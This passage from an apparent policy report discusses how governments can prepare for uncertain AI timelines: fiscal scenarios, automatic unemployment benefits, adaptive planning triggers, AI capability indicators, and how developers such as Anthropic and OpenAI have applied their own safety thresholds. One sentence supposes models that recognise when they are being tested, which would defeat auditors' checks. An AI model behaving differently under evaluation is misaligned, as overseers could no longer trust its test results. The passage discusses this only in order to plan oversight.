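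Governments can wait for observed effects, such as job losses, falling wages or rising productivity, before providing economic help, but they need to prepare the programmes beforehand. Budgeting for higher unemployment benefits, expanding retraining, and creating benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years of legislation and administration. Similarly, a government can wait for evidence of a dangerous capability before restricting a model, but it must already employ people who would recognise that capability. Although Sarma and colleagues doubt that any single result should trigger an automatic response, they want governments to have responses ready.

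This gradual approach to jobs assumes the disruption unfolds over years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automated a wide range of office work within months, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Workers would then need income for much longer than a retraining course lasts.

### The costs of acting early and late

Many advocates of early preparation argue that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators may have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have hired experts and built testing facilities sooner than it needed to, and both will have been of some use in the meantime.

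Their opponents reply that early action has drawbacks that are hard to see. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to a present one. Premature regulation may entrench large companies, which can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can. Restrictions on open models could leave a few companies in control and deprive defenders of useful tools. Some researchers might drop promising projects, and the lost discoveries would be impossible to count. Sarma and colleagues add that the lopsided-cost argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because there is always another precaution that might help prevent a catastrophe.

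A small calculation shows the strength and limits of that argument. Suppose there is a 20% chance of early arrival, which would cost an unprepared country £50 billion. The expected loss is £10 billion. If the first £100 million of preparation would reduce that expected loss by 5%, it saves £500 million on average and is clearly worthwhile. If a later £100 million would reduce it by only another 0.5%, it saves £50 million and is not worthwhile. Suppose instead that someone puts the cost of early arrival at £1,000 trillion because humanity might not survive. A measure that reduced the expected loss by one millionth would then appear to be worth £200 million, though nobody could tell whether it had any effect. The argument is useful only when its advocates can say how much a particular measure would reduce the danger.

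Much of the dispute over when to act arises because the two sides are thinking of different measures. Those who worry about acting too late are usually thinking of staff, testing and monitoring, while those who worry about acting too early are usually thinking of binding rules. A government can move testers to other work if AI progress stalls, but it cannot recover research that its rules discouraged. Someone can therefore consistently favour hiring testers now and oppose strict licensing until there is stronger evidence of danger.

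The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes immediate safeguards where harm is already documented, as with AI-assisted fraud, and monitoring with preset thresholds where a risk is only emerging. The division is sensible, but Xavier has not tested it, and some of the worst harms may come without a documented early stage.

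### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They also think that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to guide policy.

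They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Many of their proposals are also on the robust list, including technical expertise in government, whistleblower protection and AI incident reporting. They also recommend strengthening the targets of an attack. For example, a hospital that repairs its software quickly is safer whichever AI model an attacker uses.

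Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because if most people depend on the same two or three companies, one failure can harm them all. A policy designed to contain superintelligence could therefore do damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They also acknowledge that open models and more competition would help society adapt to an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

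The main objection is that resilience takes time to build and often improves only after something has gone wrong. Hospitals, for example, may need years to replace old software even after they know it is unsafe. A country that suffers a small cyberattack can learn from it before a larger one. But if AI research speeds up abruptly, the first serious failure may be too large to recover from, or others may follow before anyone has repaired the damage.

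Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this objection assumes what they dispute, namely that a sudden improvement in AI research would quickly give AI systems or their users the power to do great harm. They expect laws, physical experiments and slow-moving organisations to stand in the way. This may hold for the use of AI in medicine, where a regulator can refuse approval, but it is less reassuring about crime, because attackers do not seek approval. The ministry can fund incident reporting and better software in hospitals without settling the whole argument, but it has to take a side before it restricts open models.

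### What "no regrets" costs if progress stalls

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol, where about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed AGI. The federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also provided funding. Like the organisers of the Canadian workshop, participants favoured "no-regrets" measures. The obvious test of that label is whether a measure would still be worth the money if AI stopped improving, since a measure can be useful in many futures and still fail that test.

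The federation proposes that the government build its own capacity to evaluate advanced AI. It gives no cost, but suppose the government hired 200 specialists at $250,000 each a year, or $50 million in total. If progress stalled, they could still check the AI that hospitals, the armed forces and tax offices already use, and their tests would stay valid for longer because the models would change less. The team might be larger than necessary, but most of the money would buy something useful, so this proposal largely works on any timeline.

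The federation also proposes a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from across the US government. The hub would collect reports of AI threats, plan for emergencies and help agencies rehearse their responses. A hub that also employed 200 people would cost about the same, but would have much less to do if AI progress stalled. Criminals would still misuse existing models, as they do in GO-Science's slow-progress scenario Open Frontier, but police and cybersecurity agencies already deal with much of that. The hub would also take scarce AI experts away from those agencies, and governments usually find it hard to close an office. Running it through a ten-year stall would cost $500 million. The government could reduce this risk by starting with 20 people and agreeing in advance how to expand. A hub of that size could still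 keep contact lists current and run exercises.

As a first step, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report" from a politically prominent author with a small team of experts, to be delivered within about six months. The proposed model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, for which the Commission supplied 11 expert staff. The paper also suggests paying AI specialists several times the normal EU salary. Even 30 people at €300,000 a year would cost €4.5 million for six months, so Europe would lose very little money on the report if AI progress stalled.

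The greater danger for this proposal is that advanced AI arrives early. If the Commission ordered the report in January 2027, it would have the recommendations in July, and putting them into practice could take much longer. Negele and colleagues themselves note that only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations, or about 11%, had been fully implemented after a year. They answer that Europe may get only a few chances to respond and that mistakes would be expensive, especially if it spent hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and power and the technology then changed direction. That is a good argument for studying the largest investments before making them, but a much weaker one for delaying cheap steps such as hiring evaluators, which the Commission could take while the team was writing.

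Negele and colleagues also claim that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays useful if progress slows. This is true of technical staff and emergency procedures, but not necessarily of the very large investments they want the study to consider. They appear to recognise this, because one of their questions for the study is how Europe can avoid wasting money on premature preparation. So "no regrets" describes the study and the staff, but a government should not apply the label to everything the study might recommend.

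### AI in the official budget forecasts

Any help for displaced workers has to come out of a public budget, and official budget forecasts already include assumptions about AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes projections for the US Congress assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. CBO (2026) expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036 and unemployment to fall from 4.6% to 4.2% by 2032. It expects wider use of generative AI to contribute to faster productivity growth, but CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) still projects average economic growth of only 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

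The Trump administration assumes 3% economic growth. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) suggests that AI is a significant part of the reason. The administration projects that this growth, together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years, while CBO expects the deficit to grow from $1.9 trillion to $3.1 trillion. A government that cuts taxes or raises spending now because it expects fast growth has adopted a policy that depends on a timeline.

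Forecasters can show such risks by publishing several projections. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* describes four less favourable economic scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027 to 2036, less than 2% of the $24.4 trillion total. In March, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published a set of unemployment scenarios in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). Its July *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2026) set out several possible paths for spending, taxes and debt over 50 years, which Josephs and Miles (2026) of the OBR presented as illustrations of the pressures, "not forecasts". A finance ministry can use the same format for AI by varying its assumptions about productivity, jobs and wages.

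*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) does this for the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points a year of productivity growth from AI over the coming decade. The three economists add larger effects and follow them for 30 years, but assign no probabilities to their scenarios. Without these larger effects, federal debt would reach 175% of GDP.

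| Scenario | Extra productivity growth | Workers | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points a year | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points a year | No change | The richest fifth | 16% | 126% of GDP |
| Old jobs go and new ones emerge | 0.5 points a year | 2% fewer | The richest fifth | 16% | About 126% of GDP |
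| Owners of capital gain | 1 point a year | 6% fewer | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% of GDP |

Debt ends above its present level in all four scenarios. It is lower when the richest fifth of households receive the gains, because they pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households. In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the second, but debt is no lower because all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume is taxed at about 15%. If high earners' wages had shared in the gains, debt would have fallen to about 81% of GDP. A growth forecast alone is therefore not enough for a government to estimate how AI will affect its budget.

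Even the improvement in the first scenario may be smaller than it appears. The scenario lowers debt by 39 percentage points, but 30 of those come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For instance, pensions already in payment rise only with prices, and fewer people qualify for help with medical costs. Congress has usually let many kinds of spending keep pace with GDP. If it did so with all of this spending, the improvement would shrink to about nine points.

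Dynan and colleagues do not model a future in which AI has little effect, because it would raise no significant new questions for the budget. They also assume a moderate pace of job losses, with unemployment rising by two percentage points over three decades in their harshest scenario. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030. A finance ministry that used only Dynan and colleagues' scenarios could have a plan for a gradual decline in employment but not for a sudden one.

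### Benefits that expand when employment falls

Unemployment insurance is the obvious place to start, because it already exists and officials do not have to decide whether AI caused a dismissal. In most American states it pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan and colleagues point out that someone who has to learn a new occupation may need longer. Many gig workers are not covered, and during the COVID recession administrative systems made errors and let fraud through. Larger or longer payments would help people retrain but might lead some to delay looking for work.

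Governments can pass laws in advance that expand aid automatically when unemployment rises, so that workers don't have to wait while politicians negotiate. The United States has a permanent programme that extends unemployment benefits. Under a rule that some states have adopted, it adds 13 weeks when a state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the two previous years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households when the three-month average of national unemployment rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the past 12 months.

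Triggers based on unemployment were designed for recessions and could miss a slow loss of jobs to AI. If unemployment starts at CBO's figure of 4.2%, it rises to 5.2% over ten years in the scenario where old jobs go and new ones emerge, and to 6.2% over 30 years in the harshest scenario. In both, the national rate stays below 6.5%, though some states might reach it, and rises far too slowly to satisfy Sahm's rule. Yet in a labour force of 170 million, a 6% reduction means about 10 million fewer people have work or succeed in finding it.

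The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Suppose 62% of adults are in the labour force and 4.2% of those are unemployed, so 59.4% of adults have jobs. The harshest scenario lowers participation by four points and raises unemployment by two, which reduces the share with jobs to 54.4%. A rule that compared this share with a fixed earlier year would detect the change, but one that looked back only 12 months would not. The rule would work better if it covered only people aged 25 to 54, because an ageing population also lowers the overall share.

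This rule could also trigger extra benefits when there is little need for them. Dynan and colleagues mention a future in which employment falls because AI makes people richer and many choose to work less. A government might therefore require wages or household incomes to fall as well before payments begin. It would also need a rule for ending the payments, since employment might never return to its earlier level.

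If AI progress stalled, a law that expands benefits automatically would cost little except in ordinary recessions, when extra help is often useful anyway. The computer systems that pay the benefits would need funding immediately, but they would be useful however AI develops. Automatic benefits therefore come closer to "no regrets" than most proposals do, provided the government can borrow or tax enough to pay for them when they expand.

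Some other forms of support could also start small. Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. An American programme for workers who had lost their jobs because of trade paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. On those terms and without a cap, someone who moved from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the programme raised employment and earnings in the short run. Limiting a new version to workers displaced by AI would be hard, so Congress might have to cover many others who lost their jobs, which would make it more expensive if AI progress stalled. Retraining has a mixed record, but short courses linked to local employers have done better than most, and workers can take another one if AI changes the job market again.

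The case for a universal basic income depends heavily on the timeline. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, while total federal spending in 2026 is $7.4 trillion. That might make sense if AI permanently removed a large share of jobs and the government could tax the owners of capital. If AI stalled, it would require enormous tax rises or deep cuts to existing benefits.

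The United States has done little of the preparatory work so far. The programme that included wage insurance has lapsed, and workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim from it. Douglas Elmendorf, one of the three economists and a former director of CBO, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI will affect taxes and spending.

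## Indicators and triggers for changing the plan

A law can raise unemployment benefits automatically because a statistics office publishes the unemployment rate every month and nearly everyone accepts it. A ministry that wants to enlarge its team of AI auditors as AI improves has no such figure. It has to choose what to measure, decide in advance which result will make it act, and leave itself enough time to respond.

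### From assumptions to prepared actions

Marchau and colleagues describe Dynamic Adaptive Planning and illustrate it with Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. Planners choose an initial plan and list the conditions its success depends on. For Schiphol, these include keeping its market share and not exposing more people to noise. The planners then look for developments that could break each condition. They deal with the nearly certain ones at once, for example by compensating residents in the noisiest area. For each uncertain one, they choose an indicator, set a trigger and prepare a response.

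KLM, the airline that uses Schiphol as its hub, might move elsewhere. If 25% of KLM–Air France flights leave, the airport looks for other airlines. At 50%, it adapts the terminal to passengers who start or end their journey in Amsterdam rather than change planes there. At 80%, the planners reconsider the whole plan. The percentages are only illustrative, but the steps make sense because a small change prompts an inexpensive response and only a large one leads to a full review.

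Schiphol also keeps a design for a sixth runway ready without building it. In the example, construction starts if crosswinds occur on more than 50 days in each of two consecutive years. Having the design ready shortens the response time, and waiting for a second year keeps a single windy year from triggering an expensive project.

The ministry could do the same for its staged plan. The numbers here are invented:

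| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do a month of skilled software work unaided before the team has grown | Length of task that AI can complete | Set from the lead time | Start the conversion course for engineers |
| Companies let auditors test models before release | Leading models that auditors tested beforehand | Two releases in a row without a test | Introduce a bill that requires access |
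| Auditors find most dangerous faults | Share of deliberately planted faults that they find | Below 50% | Stop issuing certificates and fund new testing methods |
| Auditors stay in their jobs | Resignations per year | Above 20% | Raise pay, or limit moves to companies they have inspected |
| AI keeps improving | Results on new, unpublished tasks | No improvement for 12 months | Stop enlarging the team |

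The last row matters because a ministry whose triggers all led to expansion would keep growing its team even if progress stalled. Marchau and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive plan can cost more than a fixed one if no response turns out to be needed. Years of monitoring can be expensive, and politicians may resist committing in advance.

### The thresholds that protect London

A related method, Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, links measures into sequences. Planners first identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its objective, called its adaptation tipping point. They then list the measures that could follow and draw the possible routes like a metro map, with interchanges where they can switch from one measure to another. They use scenarios only after that, to estimate when each tipping point will come.

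This order helps when forecasts change often. Dutch water planners had to update their strategies after new national climate scenarios came out in 2006, and their government wanted plans that depended less on any one set of scenarios. If a flood defence works until the sea has risen by one metre, a new forecast changes only the expected date of failure. Similarly, the ministry might find that its tests work only on models that cannot recognise a test, and this would be true whether models gained that ability in 2027 or 2040.

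The Thames Estuary 2100 plan uses this approach to protect 1.4 million people and £321 billion of residential property in London and the wider estuary. Its main defence is the Thames Barrier, a set of gates across the river that England's Environment Agency closes against very high tides. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds, and the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines:

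| Indicator | Threshold | Work to finish before the river reaches it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level at Southend-on-Sea with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year | 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 m or 0.6 m | 2040 |
| Average closures of the barrier per year | 50 | Raise upstream defences by about 0.5 m | 2050 |
| Water level at the barrier with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year | 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1–1.5 m | 2070 |

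More than 50 closures a year would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the agency leave the barrier open for more tides. The threshold is an average because the number of closures varies a great deal from year to year. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports 75 closures in the 2000s but 50 in the stormy year of 2013/14. A trigger based on one year's count would have started decades of building work too soon.

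The agency has to act long before the river reaches a threshold. It expects to need the upgraded or new barrier by 2070, but design and construction take so long that it must choose an option by 2040. Keeping every option open until it chooses has a cost, because it needs rights to the land for each one.

The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several dates that the agency changed in 2023. The agency moved the first deadline for upstream defences from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from five years to between 10 and 15. With a deadline of 2040, 15 years of planning meant starting in 2025.

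Brand and Haigh explain the change upstream in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. They built a model that simulates many possible numbers of future closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. It showed that closures would average 50 a year much earlier than the agency had thought. The threshold stayed the same, and the agency learned of the new date 27 years before it.

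A ministry watching AI has a harder task than the agency watching the Thames. Sea level changes slowly, and the agency counts its own barrier closures, whereas AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI. The hardest part of the Thames plan is also still untested, because the government has yet to choose and pay for a new barrier.

### How lead time sets the trigger

Marchau and colleagues want signals that are timely and reliable. A timely signal comes early enough for the response to be working before the tipping point. A reliable one produces neither missed nor false alarms.

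For a capability that grows exponentially, a short formula gives the timely trigger. Let *C* be the level of concern, *L* the lead time of the response and *d* the capability's doubling time. During the lead time, the capability doubles *L*/*d* times, so the trigger *T* has to be

$$T = \frac{C}{2^{L/d}}$$

Suppose the ministry needs six months to recruit engineers and a year to retrain them, or 18 months in all. If the capability doubles every seven months, it will double about 2.6 times before the auditors are ready, and the trigger must sit about six times below the level of concern. If the capability doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times, and the trigger must sit about 23 times below. Other lead times give very different results:

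| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times below | 2.8 times below |
| 18 months | 6 times below | 23 times below |
| 5 years | 380 times below | 33,000 times below |

No indicator could give a useful warning while it is still hundreds or thousands of times below the dangerous level. The ministry therefore cannot rely on a trigger for the five-year programme for auditors, because it has to start or reject the programme before the evidence arrives.

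The lead time also has to include delays before anyone starts work. If testers take two months to publish a result and officials take another month to approve the money, the ministry's 18 months become 21. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger then has to be set at 1/38 of the level of concern instead of 1/23.

Nobody knows exactly how quickly AI time horizons, the length of task AI can complete, are doubling. In January 2026, METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that they had doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025 but every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. If a response takes 18 months, an 89-day doubling time would put the trigger at about 1/70 of the level of concern.

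Assuming the wrong doubling time can leave the ministry very late. If it sets its trigger assuming a doubling time of seven months and the true figure is four, it gets only about ten months' warning and its auditors are nearly eight months late. If it assumes four months and the true figure is seven, the auditors are ready more than 13 months early. Assuming 5.5 months would make them about five months late if the true figure is four and about five months early if it is seven.

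Errors in the measured level matter less. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% error shifts the date when models reach a given horizon by only about six weeks.

A ministry that wants a 90% chance of being ready should therefore use a doubling time short enough that it sees only a 10% chance of the true one being shorter. It will usually act too early, but it can reduce that waste by preparing its response in advance. Writing the course, signing contracts with teachers and keeping a list of willing engineers might cut the lead time from 18 months to six. The trigger would then be 1.8 to 2.8 times below the level of concern, and the choice between the two doubling times would hardly matter.

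### What the available indicators can show

Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, planners should rethink any plan that assumes a late arrival. Suppose the ministry sets its level of concern at a four-week project, or 160 hours of skilled work, and tracks METR's time horizon at 50% success. With an 18-month lead time, it would need to act when the horizon reaches 27 hours if horizons double every seven months, or 7 hours if they double every four.

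The 7-hour and 27-hour figures are both awkward triggers. AI has already passed 7 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, at 16 or more. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not tell the ministry with confidence when a model passed 27 hours. In June it also described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

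AI would go from 12 hours in February 2026 to 160 hours in about May 2027 if the doubling time is four months, or in about April 2028 if it is seven. If the ministry started now, its auditors would be ready around May 2028, a year late on the faster trend and a month late on the slower one.

The choice of success rate matters as much as the trend. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was more than ten times longer at 50% success than at 80%. If that gap persists, AI will reach a 160-hour horizon at 80% success 14 to 24 months after it does at 50%. An official worried about criminals using AI might choose 50%, because a criminal can try again after a failure, while one worried about AI replacing engineers might prefer 80% or more.

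METR's November report on Anthropic is about a benchmark index, so it doesn't give a new doubling time for horizons. But if a capability that had been doubling every four months began to grow only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the ministry would have to lower its trigger from 1/23 of the level of concern to about 1/58.

Benchmarks have a fixed ceiling, which is the opposite of the problem with METR's tasks. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, among the tests on which AI remained well below experts. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems.

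A trigger set 23 times below a score of 90% would be about 4%, or fewer than two of the 43 problems in that tier. One lucky answer could set it off, or a flawed question could keep it from going off. Scores also tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so it is hard to predict from a low score when a high one will follow. Sarma and colleagues add that benchmark questions can leak into training data, and they recommend tests with new questions every month or with questions that developers never see. Such tests would make the scores more trustworthy, but the ministry would still need harder ones as AI improved.

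The share of AI research that AI does by itself may be the most important indicator, because it directly affects how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing plans when AI substantially automates more than 50% of this research. It is not clear whether Anthropic has passed that mark. In June the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, up from less than 1% in February. An official could argue either that Anthropic passed the mark long ago or that it has not yet done so, depending on which figure they chose.

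Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure, and outsiders cannot easily replicate them. A company that faced new restrictions at 50% would have a reason to define automation narrowly. Sarma and colleagues want developers to agree on a standard measure, though they expect companies to hesitate because the results could help competitors or attract regulators. Even an agreed measure would give little warning, because the share grew from below 1% to 26% in six months and would pass 50% if it doubled once more.

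None of these indicators is good enough to use alone. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect ones and checking them far more often than once a year. The ministry could act when two out of three point the same way, provided they don't all rely on one company's data. It should also not wait for the harm itself before acting. Marchau and colleagues report that indicators tied directly to a policy's objective often depend on rare extreme events, which makes them poor at revealing a trend. A serious AI-enabled attack would be such an indicator for the ministry.

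### How developers have treated their own thresholds

AI companies have used triggers in their safety policies for several years. Mengesha writes that these policies have clear internal triggers and "firm pre-commitments to halt or withhold deployment" if safeguards are missing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

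There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company pauses and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous capability a few months later from a less careful developer. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed for weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. But a government whose plans relied on Anthropic stopping at a certain point would have lost that protection without having a say. The new condition is also least likely to produce a pause when several companies are approaching the danger at about the same time.

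OpenAI acted when a model reached a threshold. Its Preparedness Framework has two main levels of danger, High and Critical. In February it treated a model as High for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. It limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks.

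OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that triggers can work than Anthropic's revision is. OpenAI acted before it was certain, and it restricted the dangerous capability without withholding the whole model. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and chose the response, so the case does not show what it would do if the only adequate response were to give up a product.

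The speed should worry governments too. OpenAI's first Critical model came only about seven months after its first High one. A government that had begun an 18-month response to the High model would have been ready in August 2027, 11 months after OpenAI announced the Critical one.

### The cost of a wrong alarm

A trigger that rarely misses a danger will often raise false alarms. How many the ministry should accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that enlarging the team unnecessarily wastes £10 million, while lacking the auditors when the country needs them costs £90 million more than having them. If *p* is the probability that the danger arrives within the lead time, the ministry should enlarge the team when 90*p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 10%.

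A more drastic response needs a higher trigger. If suspending a model unnecessarily cost £810 million and failing to suspend a dangerous one still cost £90 million, the ministry should act only when *p* was above 90%. Separate triggers for training staff, demanding access and restricting models therefore make sense, even if they all use the same indicator.

When the ministry acts at a probability of 10%, nine out of ten alarms will be false, and ministers should know this before the first alarm. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. A ministry that enlarged its team twice for no visible reason might struggle to get money a third time, even though both decisions were sensible.

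Asking for confirmation reduces false alarms but takes time. If the ministry waited for two high readings three months apart, as Schiphol waits for a second windy year, a capability that doubles every four months would grow by nearly 70% between readings. To keep the same warning time, the ministry would have to lower its trigger by about 40%.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that when harm can spread between connected systems, missing a real warning is often worse than acting on a false one. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which early border closures work much better than late ones even though officials know less at the time. The damage from delay multiplies, while the cost of early action usually grows at a steady rate. For example, if the damage from a fault starts at £1 million and doubles every month, it reaches £64 million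 after six months, while extra safeguards at £1 million a month would have cost £6 million over the same period.

The argument depends on whether the harm spreads. Kolt and colleagues accept this and would look at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, such as power or water networks. The harm from a fault in one museum's chatbot will not double every month. Early restrictions can also do harm that grows, since preventing one discovery may delay several later ones. Their reasoning supports a low trigger for AI in critical infrastructure more strongly than for AI in general.

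### Automatic action or review

Sarma and colleagues oppose "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations, saturated benchmarks designed to last for years and reached the public very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to prompt reassessment and give officials a common vocabulary.

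The dispute over Anthropic's 80% and 26% figures suggests that fixed triggers can be hard to apply. If a law had imposed restrictions once AI automated half of AI research, lawyers might now be arguing over what "automated" means. A fixed rule can also take effect for the wrong reason. A model's skill at mathematics would have set off a trigger tied to FrontierMath, but that skill may be a poor guide to whether hospitals need auditors.

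Another explanation for the lack of response to past milestones is that few governments had promised to do anything when AI passed an examination, so officials could treat each result as interesting and wait for the next. Requiring only a review would let them keep doing so. Ministries, like the companies that Mengesha expects to resist firm promises, have reasons to avoid commitments that might embarrass them. But if a capability doubles every four months, an eight-month review would let it grow fourfold before anyone started work on a response that itself takes 18 months.

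Kolt and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act lets officials update important provisions but does not specify what information should prompt an update. They think this discretion may be better than detailed rules, which cannot anticipate every case. But they criticise regulators who postpone decisions until the evidence is complete. They want officials to act on interim results, for instance by tightening a safety standard when early tests reveal a dangerous capability.

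To make promises harder to break, Mengesha proposes letting companies and agencies that file plans in his public registry post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. A company might respond by choosing triggers it never expected to reach, so Mengesha would have an independent panel set the scenarios and would reward better plans with benefits such as eligibility for government contracts. Nobody has tried this for AI, and the bond would have to be very large to matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

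The ministry can handle different responses differently. If an unnecessary response would be cheap and easy to reverse, as with the conversion course, the ministry can set the money aside now and release it automatically when the trigger is met. For restrictions on models, which are expensive and open to dispute, the trigger could start a review with a deadline of, say, 30 days. The minister would then have to act or publish the reasons for not acting, which leaves room for judgement when an indicator is misleading.

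The ministry can still change its own rules, as Anthropic did. Parliament could make that harder by putting the deadline into law and asking an independent body to announce when AI has reached the trigger. Those steps take time, so Parliament would have to act before the indicator got close to the trigger.

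## How a published forecast changes what it forecasts

Publishing an AI forecast can change when advanced AI arrives, because its readers include investors, engineers and ministers whose decisions affect the timing. If a ministry announces a 40% chance of early arrival, some of these people will act on it, and the chance may then no longer be 40%. Forecasters call this feedback, or reflexivity. It does not occur when the Environment Agency forecasts the level of the Thames, because the forecast does not affect how fast the river rises.

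### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a healthy bank in 1932 whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail and queue to withdraw their money. The bank cannot repay everyone at once, so it fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. He pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but two countries that both believe war is inevitable may arm themselves as a precaution, alarm each other, and end up fighting.

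A self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", changes people's behavior in a way that makes the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and fill it.

Feedback also distorts forecasters' reputations. Merton warned that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy can point to the outcome as proof that they were right from the start. But when an official's warning prevents an AI disaster, the warning looks like a mistake because the disaster never happened.

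### A forecast that stays true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would respond to them and change the result. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, answered that a forecaster who knows how people will respond can allow for it.

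Let *p* be the published probability that transformative AI arrives before 2030, and let *R*(*p*) be the true probability once people have responded. The forecast stays true after publication if

$$p = R(p)$$

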